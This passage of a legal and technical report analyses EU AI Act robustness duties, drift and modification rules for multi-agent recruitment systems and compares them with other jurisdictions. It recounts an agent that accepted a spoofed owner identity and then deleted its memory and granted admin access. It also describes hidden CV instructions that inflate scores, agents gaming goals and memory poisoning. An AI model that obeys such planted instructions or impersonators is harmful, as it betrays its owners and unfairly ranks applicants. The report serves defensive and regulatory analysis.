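Agents also need to verify who is giving them orders. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher who changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the original chat channel, the agent detected that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrator access.

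Each agent can sign its messages cryptographically, so that the receiving agent's model does not have to infer the sender's identity from a name or tone of voice. Ordinary software can check the signature and a list of permitted instructions before the message reaches the model. For example, the CV reader might be allowed to send records to the orchestrator but not to message the email agent. Nannini and colleagues mention one such design, SEAgent, which enforces these boundaries in the communication between agents rather than through each agent's instructions.

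The recruitment firm bought two of its four agents from other companies, so all three companies would have to support the same system of signatures. Even then, a signature proves only who sent a message. In the earlier example, the orchestrator sent the hidden sentence to the email agent, so its signature would have been valid. Access control between agents therefore complements the separation of instructions from data but cannot replace it.

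### Does Article 15(5) require limits outside the model?

Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act requires these limits for high-risk agents. They cite Article 15(4), but the duty to resist deliberate attacks is in Article 15(5). They reason that a high-risk system must withstand such attacks and that an instruction to the model cannot guarantee this, so the provider must make restricted actions technically impossible.

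Article 15(5) of the Act requires resilience and technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but it doesn't mention permissions or the design of agents. A provider could argue that it may achieve that resilience in any way it likes, including with a very resistant model.

Providers of most high-risk agents should not be able to justify relying on the model alone to resist attacks. They must take account of the state of the art, and there is now strong evidence that attackers can defeat model-based defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise concludes that such defences are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers, and recommends least privilege, separating instructions from data and controlling where information flows. Article 15(5) also requires providers to control attacks as well as prevent them, and a provider that relies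 only on refusals has no means of controlling an attack once the model fails to refuse. Instead of strict permissions, a provider could require human approval or cap the number of emails the agent can send, but these are also limits outside the model.

How much a provider must do depends on what is "appropriate". Restricting the email agent to the address on the application form takes little effort and barely reduces accuracy, so a firm would struggle to justify leaving it out. But if Multi-CaMeL cut the share of vacancies the system handles correctly from 87% to 66%, the firm could reasonably say that the loss put its compliance with the accuracy requirement at risk, and that narrower permissions with human approval were a better balance. An agent that only suggests interview times to a recruiter, and cannot send anything, may need little beyond a resistant model.

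### Harm within permitted rights

The most serious objection to relying on permissions is that an agent can do harm without exceeding them. For example, if the ranking agent obeys the hidden request for the highest score, mentioned earlier, and gives the applicant 95 points instead of 60, it has used no forbidden tool and sent nothing to anyone. CaMeL would not prevent this either, because the quarantined model still has to read the CV, and its answer becomes the score. If the plan is to invite everyone with more than 80 points, the applicant gets an interview through a step the planner intended.

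Nannini and colleagues recognise this kind of attack. They cite a survey which found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with rights they legitimately hold. They present enforcement outside the model as the way to close this gap, but this is only partly convincing because the ranking agent still needs the right to rank and could still do harm with it. Narrower rights do reduce the damage, for example by preventing the agent from changing other candidates' records.

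A manipulated score is an altered output, which Article 15(5) covers, so the provider needs measures that protect the score itself as well as limits on permissions. The software could compare the text in the CV file with the text visible on the page, which would expose white lettering. The ranking agent could score only the fixed fields from the CV reader, so that it never receives the applicant's own sentences, though a false qualification would still get through unless somebody checked it. The firm could also plant hidden instructions in test CVs, let testers adapt them over many attempts, and record how much the scores change.

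Recruiters can catch some of the rest by reading the CVs of the ten highest-ranked candidates. They will notice an applicant with no relevant experience who has jumped from 200th place to 3rd, but not a reasonably strong one who has moved from 12th to 8th. The candidate who dropped from 10th to 11th as a result will not be called and will not learn why.

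## When changed behaviour requires a new assessment

Before the first sale, the recruitment firm assesses a system with particular models, tools and permissions. A year later the system may behave differently, because somebody updated it or because it adapted by itself. If the change is a substantial modification, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment.

### The legal tests

Under Article 3(23), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

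1. It happens after the system goes on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, more broadly covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example.

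According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the firm must repeat the assessment even if it sells no more copies and the supermarket chain keeps using the system. The firm need not redo every test, though. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that EU product guidance lets a company keep its test results for anything the change did not affect.

Article 43(4) exempts a change to a system that keeps learning after release from a new assessment if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of credit-scoring software could document that the software retrains every month on new repayment records, and that the old version stays in use if recall falls below 58%. Retraining within those limits would be exempt, but adding applicants' shopping histories would not. The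 final text of the 2026 amendment leaves this exemption unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026).

Product law has an older test for software, in the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The guide is not binding, but national authorities rely on it heavily. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, an update creates a new product if all three of these statements are true:

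1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the manufacturer did not anticipate this in the initial risk assessment.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody makes the updated product available or puts it into service.

The AI Act's test is broader than the older one because it does not require the risk to increase, and because Article 43(4) makes the third part of the older test largely irrelevant.

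### Five changes in the recruitment system

| Change | Substantial under the AI Act? | Does the learning exemption help? | Blue Guide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator picks a degree-checking service from a documented list | No, if the firm assessed the whole list | Not needed | Not met |
| The firm adds a tool that scores video interviews | Probably | No | Probably met |
| The system's memory of past vacancies grows | Depends on the limits the firm set and tested | Possibly | Third part unclear |
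| Google updates Gemini | Depends on the effects and on what the firm planned | No | Met if the update adds unforeseen risk |
| The orchestrator starts searching for candidates' names online | Probably | No | Third part unclear |

Nannini and colleagues count choosing a tool from a documented catalogue as normal behaviour, provided the firm foresaw the choice, tested it and assessed its risks. A firm could list 500 tools to avoid future assessments, but it would then have to assess the risks of all of them.

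**A new tool.** CERRE uses almost the same example, in which a retailer adds video analysis to a system for screening applications. It considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate the change. By contrast, a tool that only gives the email agent the dates of public holidays would hardly affect compliance.

**Growing memory.** The system seems to be learning as its memory grows, although one could argue otherwise because the language model stays the same. The preamble describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that ranks cashiers differently because it remembers earlier vacancies. The firm could therefore use the exemption if it had set limits on the memory in advance and had tested the system with a full memory. For instance, the limits could be that the memory holds only recruiters'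 stated preferences and deletes them after six months. Spain's data protection authority already recommends strict retention periods for agents' memory and separate memories for different users and tasks.

Replacing Gemini with a newer version is not learning by the recruitment system, so the firm has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition. If the firm writes only "we will install new versions of Gemini" in its documentation, it has foreseen the update but not its effects. A better plan would name the tests that each new version must pass, the minimum scores and what happens if it fails. The next section covers the United States' formal procedure for such plans for medical devices. The firm's written agreement with Google should also require advance notice of updates.

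The orchestrator has a search tool for looking up employers. If it starts to search for the candidates themselves, without anyone having planned this, it may find their age, religion or health problems, and these could influence the ranking. The new behaviour could be a substantial modification even if the firm changed nothing, because Article 3(23) does not say that a person must make the change, and the learning exemption would be unnecessary if automatic changes could never be substantial modifications. If the firm argues instead that the system could always have done this and the tests failed to reveal it, it concedes that the original assessment was defective.

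### Small updates and security fixes

A series of harmless updates can add up to a harmful change. Suppose the recruitment firm accepts any update that lowers the share of correct shortlists by no more than one percentage point. After ten updates, the share could have fallen from 90% to 80%, though no single update looked serious. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether small changes have together become a substantial modification, though it wants regulators to weigh the extra work for companies. This need not be much work. If the firm compares each new version with the originally assessed one rather than the previous one, it will notice the decline after two or three updates.

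Changing one system can also affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. One company recalibrates its software for predicting surgical risk, as planned, and the software becomes more accurate. But a second system raises alarms based on those predictions, and its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody changed it. The recruitment firm faces the same problem whenever the supplier updates the CV reader. Since the firm's agents probably count as one system, it has to retest the whole system, not only the CV reader.

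Under the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, reproduced on Prighter's *Recital 39* page, an update designed to reduce cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if the product keeps its intended purpose. The AI Act has no such rule. If the recruitment firm adopts multi-CaMeL, the defence against prompt injection that made agents complete fewer tasks, the change would be an ordinary security update under the Cyber Resilience Act. But because it affects accuracy, the AI Act may require a new assessment. A firm worried about the paperwork might postpone the defence. It can avoid the problem by planning for such updates in the initial assessment, including the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.

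In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, which should eventually clarify these cases, but it does not appear to have published them by early December. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, recommends that the guidelines list examples of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications, and that routine updates should normally not qualify.

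### How to measure behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how a deployed system acts, without any deliberate new release. Growing memory and unplanned habits can cause it, as can changes in an outside tool or the feedback loops discussed under robustness. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so the firm needs a way to tell the two apart. Nannini and colleagues propose a combination of measures, which the firm could apply as follows:

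1. **Set a baseline.** During the conformity assessment, the firm records how often the system produces a correct shortlist, how often it does something harmful and which tools it uses.
2. **Keep versioned records.** At regular intervals, it saves the list of tools, the contents of the memory and the permissions. It should also record the model version.
3. **Repeat the tests.** Every month, it tests a copy of the live system, including its memory, on past vacancies.
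4. **Set a threshold for review.** If the results cross it, somebody follows a written procedure to decide whether there has been a substantial modification.

The firm can use the records to look for causes. If the system does worse in June than in March, the firm can repeat the June test with the March memory. If the results recover, the change in memory probably caused the decline.

### A bad month or a real decline?

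Suppose the system produced correct shortlists 90% of the time in the assessment, and the firm now tests it on 200 newly chosen past vacancies every month. In June it gets 172 right, or 86%.

If nothing has changed, the expected number is 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. The chance of 172 or fewer in a single test is about 4%. But the firm runs 12 tests a year. If it started a review at every result of 172 or below, a stable system would cause at least one false alarm in about 41% of years.

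The firm could lower the threshold to 168. The chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.5% a month, or 6% a year. But if the true rate had dropped to 86%, a monthly test would detect this only about 23% of the time. The firm would need about 930 vacancies a month to detect it 90% of the time with the same rate of false alarms.

Combining months is cheaper but slower. Three monthly results of 172 in a row total 516 out of 600. A total that low would occur only about once in 1,000 times if the true rate were still 90%. By then, the system would have been making more mistakes for three months. Reusing the same vacancies can also reduce random variation, because some vacancies are always easy and others always hard. The firm must then keep the tests out of the system's memory, or the system may reuse stored answers.

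A statistical threshold does not determine whether the law requires a new assessment. With 100,000 tests, the firm could detect a drop from 90% to 89.5%, which may not matter. The average could also stay at 90% while the system became worse for people with career breaks and better for everyone else. The firm therefore needs separate baselines for the groups most at risk, each with enough test cases of its own.

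### What is known about drift in agents

Direct evidence is limited. Nannini and colleagues rely mainly on Rath's study of systems with several language-model agents. The study proposes an Agent Stability Index and distinguishes semantic, coordination and behavioural drift. According to Nannini and colleagues, it shows that the decline is measurable but not steady, so current monitoring may miss it. They give no figures for how large the decline was or how long it took. This evidence supports taking drift seriously, but the recruitment firm cannot use it to estimate how quickly its own system might change.

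They also cite a survey documenting agents that met their goal as written but defeated its purpose, and poisoned memories that changed an agent's behaviour only in certain situations. Both show that an agent can behave differently from what its provider assessed. But an agent may exploit a badly written goal from its first day, and poisoning is an attack, so neither shows how often agents drift in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues measured unreliability, but this is not evidence of drift either, because they compared repeated runs of the same tasks and did not follow one deployed agent over months.

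### Can an agent with untraceable drift comply?

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. Their argument has five steps:

1. A conformity assessment covers a system only within the range of behaviour that the provider assessed.
2. The provider must be able to show that the system stays within that range, and detect when it does not.
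3. If drift is untraceable, the provider cannot distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, so it cannot do this.
4. It therefore cannot show that the system meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.
5. A provider may not sell a high-risk system without showing that it meets the requirements.

The Act supports the second step well. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, and Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification.

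One objection to the third step is that a provider may not need to trace drift if it limits what the system can do. If the email agent's software allows it to write only to the address on the application form, the firm knows that the agent will not email strangers, however its behaviour changes. The firm can also remove causes of drift by erasing the memory after each vacancy and using a fixed version of the model. The objection is strong for actions that software can block, but much weaker for the ranking agent, which could gradually start to mark down older candidates without exceeding any permission.

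A second objection is that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 9 allows some remaining risk. The provider therefore does not have to detect every change or explain its cause. In the example above, detecting a four-point drop within three months might be enough if recruiters check the shortlists. But a provider that cannot detect even large changes does not know how accurate or robust its system is, so it cannot show that the level is appropriate.

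The conclusion is therefore sound for systems whose important changes the provider can neither detect nor prevent. It is less clear how many systems that covers. Nannini and colleagues add that the tools needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist in published form, which would rule out almost every high-risk multi-agent system. But they also describe snapshots, monitoring and thresholds as a minimum way to comply. If those measures work even roughly, much drift is traceable and the broader claim fails.

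The paper also wrongly describes the requirements as "already binding" and as the current legal position. The duties did not apply in April 2026. Elsewhere, the paper gives August 2026 as the expected start of enforcement, and the amendment has since postponed the start to December 2027 at the earliest.

It is also doubtful whether drift without a new release counts as the significant design change that ends the exemption for older systems. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 might therefore behave quite differently by 2030 without ever needing an assessment under the Act.

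## What other countries require

Outside the EU, few laws require a company to show that an AI system is accurate, robust and secure before selling it. The main exception in this comparison is American law on medical devices. Other binding laws mostly concern transparency, risk management or harmful content, and most of the detailed advice on AI agents is voluntary.

### Medical devices in the United States

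The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before anyone can sell them. The maker of the mammogram software would have to show that it is safe and effective, or at least as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The FDA judges the evidence for each AI device individually and sets no single minimum accuracy for all of them.

Cybersecurity duties are also binding under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker of a device that can connect to the internet must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after the sale. The section does not mention attacks specific to AI. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers such attacks, including data poisoning and model evasion (adversarial examples), but guidance does not bind manufacturers.

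For updates, the FDA has a procedure called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, which the mammogram firm might fill in like this:

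1. **The planned changes.** The software may use a different cut-off score on each new type of X-ray machine.
2. **The method.** The firm tests each new cut-off on images from 10,000 women. It adopts the cut-off only if the software finds at least 64% of cancers and flags at most 5% of healthy women.
3. **The impact.** A cut-off that is too high misses cancers, and one that is too low sends healthy women for further tests.

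For the new machine in the earlier example, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 55 would raise the share of cancers found from 50% to 66%. The machine would flag 4.8% of healthy women, so the change would pass. The FDA might still object to the method, because with 100 cancers among 10,000 women, the share found has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The final guidance also explains when a change requires a new application even with a plan, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Using the mammogram software to read ultrasound scans would almost certainly require one.

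The EU's exemption for predetermined changes covers only systems that keep learning after release, while the FDA's procedure also covers updates the manufacturer makes itself. The FDA reviews the plan for changes in advance, but a European firm that assesses its own recruitment tool may learn only during an investigation that the authority considers its plan too vague.

### Colorado's reduced AI law

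Colorado's AI law is binding but does not apply until 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect and would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new law drops that duty and the annual impact assessments, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law also drops mandatory risk-management programmes.

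The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services, for example by ranking job applicants. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt. The law sets no level of accuracy, robustness or security and names no attacks.

If the four-agent recruitment system were on sale in Colorado, the software firm would have to tell the supermarket chain about the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. If a new version of Gemini were likely to change the rankings materially, the firm would have to notify the chain within a reasonable time, but would not have to reassess the system.

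The law treats suppliers differently from EU law. A company that makes a component for use in such a system is itself a developer, so the maker of the CV reader could have its own duty to provide documentation. The law excludes anyone whose component becomes part of a covered system without their actual knowledge, so the maker of the outside agent that wrongly reported that a Peruvian university did not exist would probably have no duties. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the attorney general's August draft rules extend obligations to "midstream developers", which could affect firms that assemble systems from other companies' parts.

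An employer that rejects an applicant must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what part the technology played in the decision. The applicant can then ask for the correction of false personal data and for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". The graduate of the Peruvian university could have the false entry about the degree corrected. The right to correction does not cover the score, so the graduate would need the human review to regain a place on the shortlist.

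Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. The court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

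Colorado's details were still unsettled this autumn. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January as the deadline for final rules, the same day companies must start complying. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of compliance. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that offer would not bind later enforcement decisions.

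In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start of Colorado's new statute. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the start date as 1 January, when California's rules on automated decisions also begin.

### NIST's voluntary work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done much of the US government's technical work on securing agents. Private companies don't have to follow any of it unless a contract or law requires them to.

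In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on three kinds of risk:

- attacks through data, such as indirect prompt injection and data poisoning
- models in which somebody has deliberately placed a backdoor
- models that cause harm although nobody has tampered with them, for example by pursuing the wrong objective

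The third kind goes beyond the deliberate attacks in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. NIST also asked which threats are unique to multi-agent systems, and what documentation model developers should give firms that build agents. The software firm has to negotiate for much of that information under Article 25.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage companies from using agents. Most respondents thought established security principles still apply but need adapting.

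In February, NIST began a broader programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It includes voluntary guidelines to inform standards written by industry, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how agents prove their identity. This research would help the email agent check who is giving it orders.

NIST has not yet issued security controls specifically for agents. It plans "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October, lists a proposed overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The only outline available is for the predictive AI overlay. The project covers the same systems as before, but its title changed because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super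 Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

Two more recent documents are closer to practical use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sets out a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, which NIST (2026) describes as focused on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) deals with agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing, as Anthropic's models did. Its ten practices include giving agents only the access they need and limiting communication between them to intended channels.

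### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It is binding and, like the EU's law, singles out certain uses, which it calls high-impact AI. These include medical devices, energy supply, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users, keep records and be able to explain results as far as technically feasible. As enacted, the Act sets no minimum accuracy for these systems, names no specific types of attack on AI and has no separate category for agents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

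China regulates generative AI mainly through the services companies offer to the public. Its Interim Measures of 2023 are binding and require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Authorities can order corrections or suspend a service. The measures contain no separate rules for agents.

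China has gone further than the others in setting numerical thresholds. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that calls for at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The document is not itself law, but companies use it to prepare for the binding assessment. The thresholds concern prohibited and harmful content, including political content, and don't measure how well a model performs tasks such as ranking job applicants.

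### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before using an agent, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. This means restricting an agent's tools and data, and requiring human approval for important actions. The framework also recommends testing agents individually and together, which would help the recruitment firm find an instruction that passes harmlessly through the CV reader and then misleads the email agent.

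The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and it lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks. It became the basis for the European standard EN 304 223. The Code covers only security and does not set a level of accuracy.

British, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises the guidance as saying that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, limit each agent's permissions, keep people in control and assume that agents will behave unexpectedly.

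### The rules compared

The table gives the South Korean, Chinese, Singaporean and British rules as they stood in the versions described above.

| Rules | Systems covered | Performance level set? | AI-specific attacks named? | Agents addressed? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding, high-risk duties from December 2027) | High-risk systems | "Appropriate", no number | Yes | Only as AI systems | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
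| US medical device law (binding) | Medical devices | Case by case | Only in draft guidance | Not separately | FDA can refuse or stop sales |
| Colorado (binding from January 2027) | Systems that influence important decisions | No | No | Not separately | Up to $20,000 per violation, often after 60 days to correct it |
| NIST (voluntary) | AI systems generally, with separate work on agents | No | Yes | Yes, but controls unfinished | Nothing by itself |
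| South Korea (binding) | High-impact AI | No | No | Not separately | Orders and fines of up to 30 million won |
| China (binding measures, supporting standards) | Public generative AI services | For content safety only | Not in the 2023 measures | Not separately | Corrections or suspension |
| Singapore (voluntary) | Agents | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| United Kingdom (voluntary) | AI systems | No | Yes | Not separately | Nothing by itself |

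None of these rules specifies how accurate a recruitment or credit-scoring system must be. The EU does not either, and leaves that decision to providers. Countries also give similar advice on agents, recommending that their permissions be limited and that a person approve important actions.

All the documents that discuss agents in detail are voluntary. The binding laws either treat agents like any other AI system or do not mention them, but they can still apply to agents. Colorado's law, for example, would cover an agent that ranks applicants, but it does not require the firm to protect that agent against prompt injection.

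The laws also differ in what a company must prove, and when. The FDA requires evidence before the sale and checks it. The EU will also require evidence before the sale, but for most listed uses the provider will check its own evidence. Colorado requires documentation and explanations but no proof that the system works well.

### Proof before sale or liability afterwards

Supporters of binding duties that apply before a system is sold can point to harms that victims cannot see. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants overall but 15% of those with career breaks. If 200 qualified people with career breaks apply in a year, it wrongly rejects 30 of them instead of 20. None of the 30 can tell whether the fault is why they were rejected, so few will sue. A test on 1,000 past applications from qualified people with career breaks would show the difference clearly, but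 only the provider or a large employer could run it.

Liability also depends on enforcement. Applicants can learn from Colorado's notices that a system influenced the decision, but not whether it made a mistake. For the first financial year, the state legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. That may be enough to pursue a few obvious violations, but hardly enough to examine the accuracy of every hiring tool in the state.

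One argument for guidance rather than law is that the technology changes quickly. Researchers broke most of the 12 published defences described earlier, and a law that prescribed one of the broken defences would have required companies to install something ineffective. NIST can revise its guidance without waiting for a legislature. The EU's experience also supports this argument, since it had to postpone its requirements largely because the standards were late.

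Cost is another objection. Many technology companies feared that Colorado's original act would drive firms out of the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Testing before sale costs the same whether or not a system ever harms anyone, and it burdens small firms most. Under liability, a company pays for the harm it causes. It also has a reason to follow good guidance, because a court may treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care.

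That last argument works only where a law demands reasonable care. Colorado removed its specific duty, so someone harmed by an insecure hiring agent there would have to rely on general law, such as product liability, which may not apply. Guidance also does not ensure that systems are tested. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt Labs welcomed NIST's initiative but told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "standards alone will not prevent abuse", and called for continuous testing and simulated attacks.

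The case for duties before sale is therefore stronger for decisions about jobs, loans and medical treatment, where people often cannot discover an error or undo its effects. A law can require the recruitment firm to show that hidden instructions in a CV do not change the ranking, while leaving the choice of technical defences to guidance that experts revise every few months. Guidance and ordinary liability are probably enough for an agent that books meeting rooms, because the user notices a mistake at once and can correct it.
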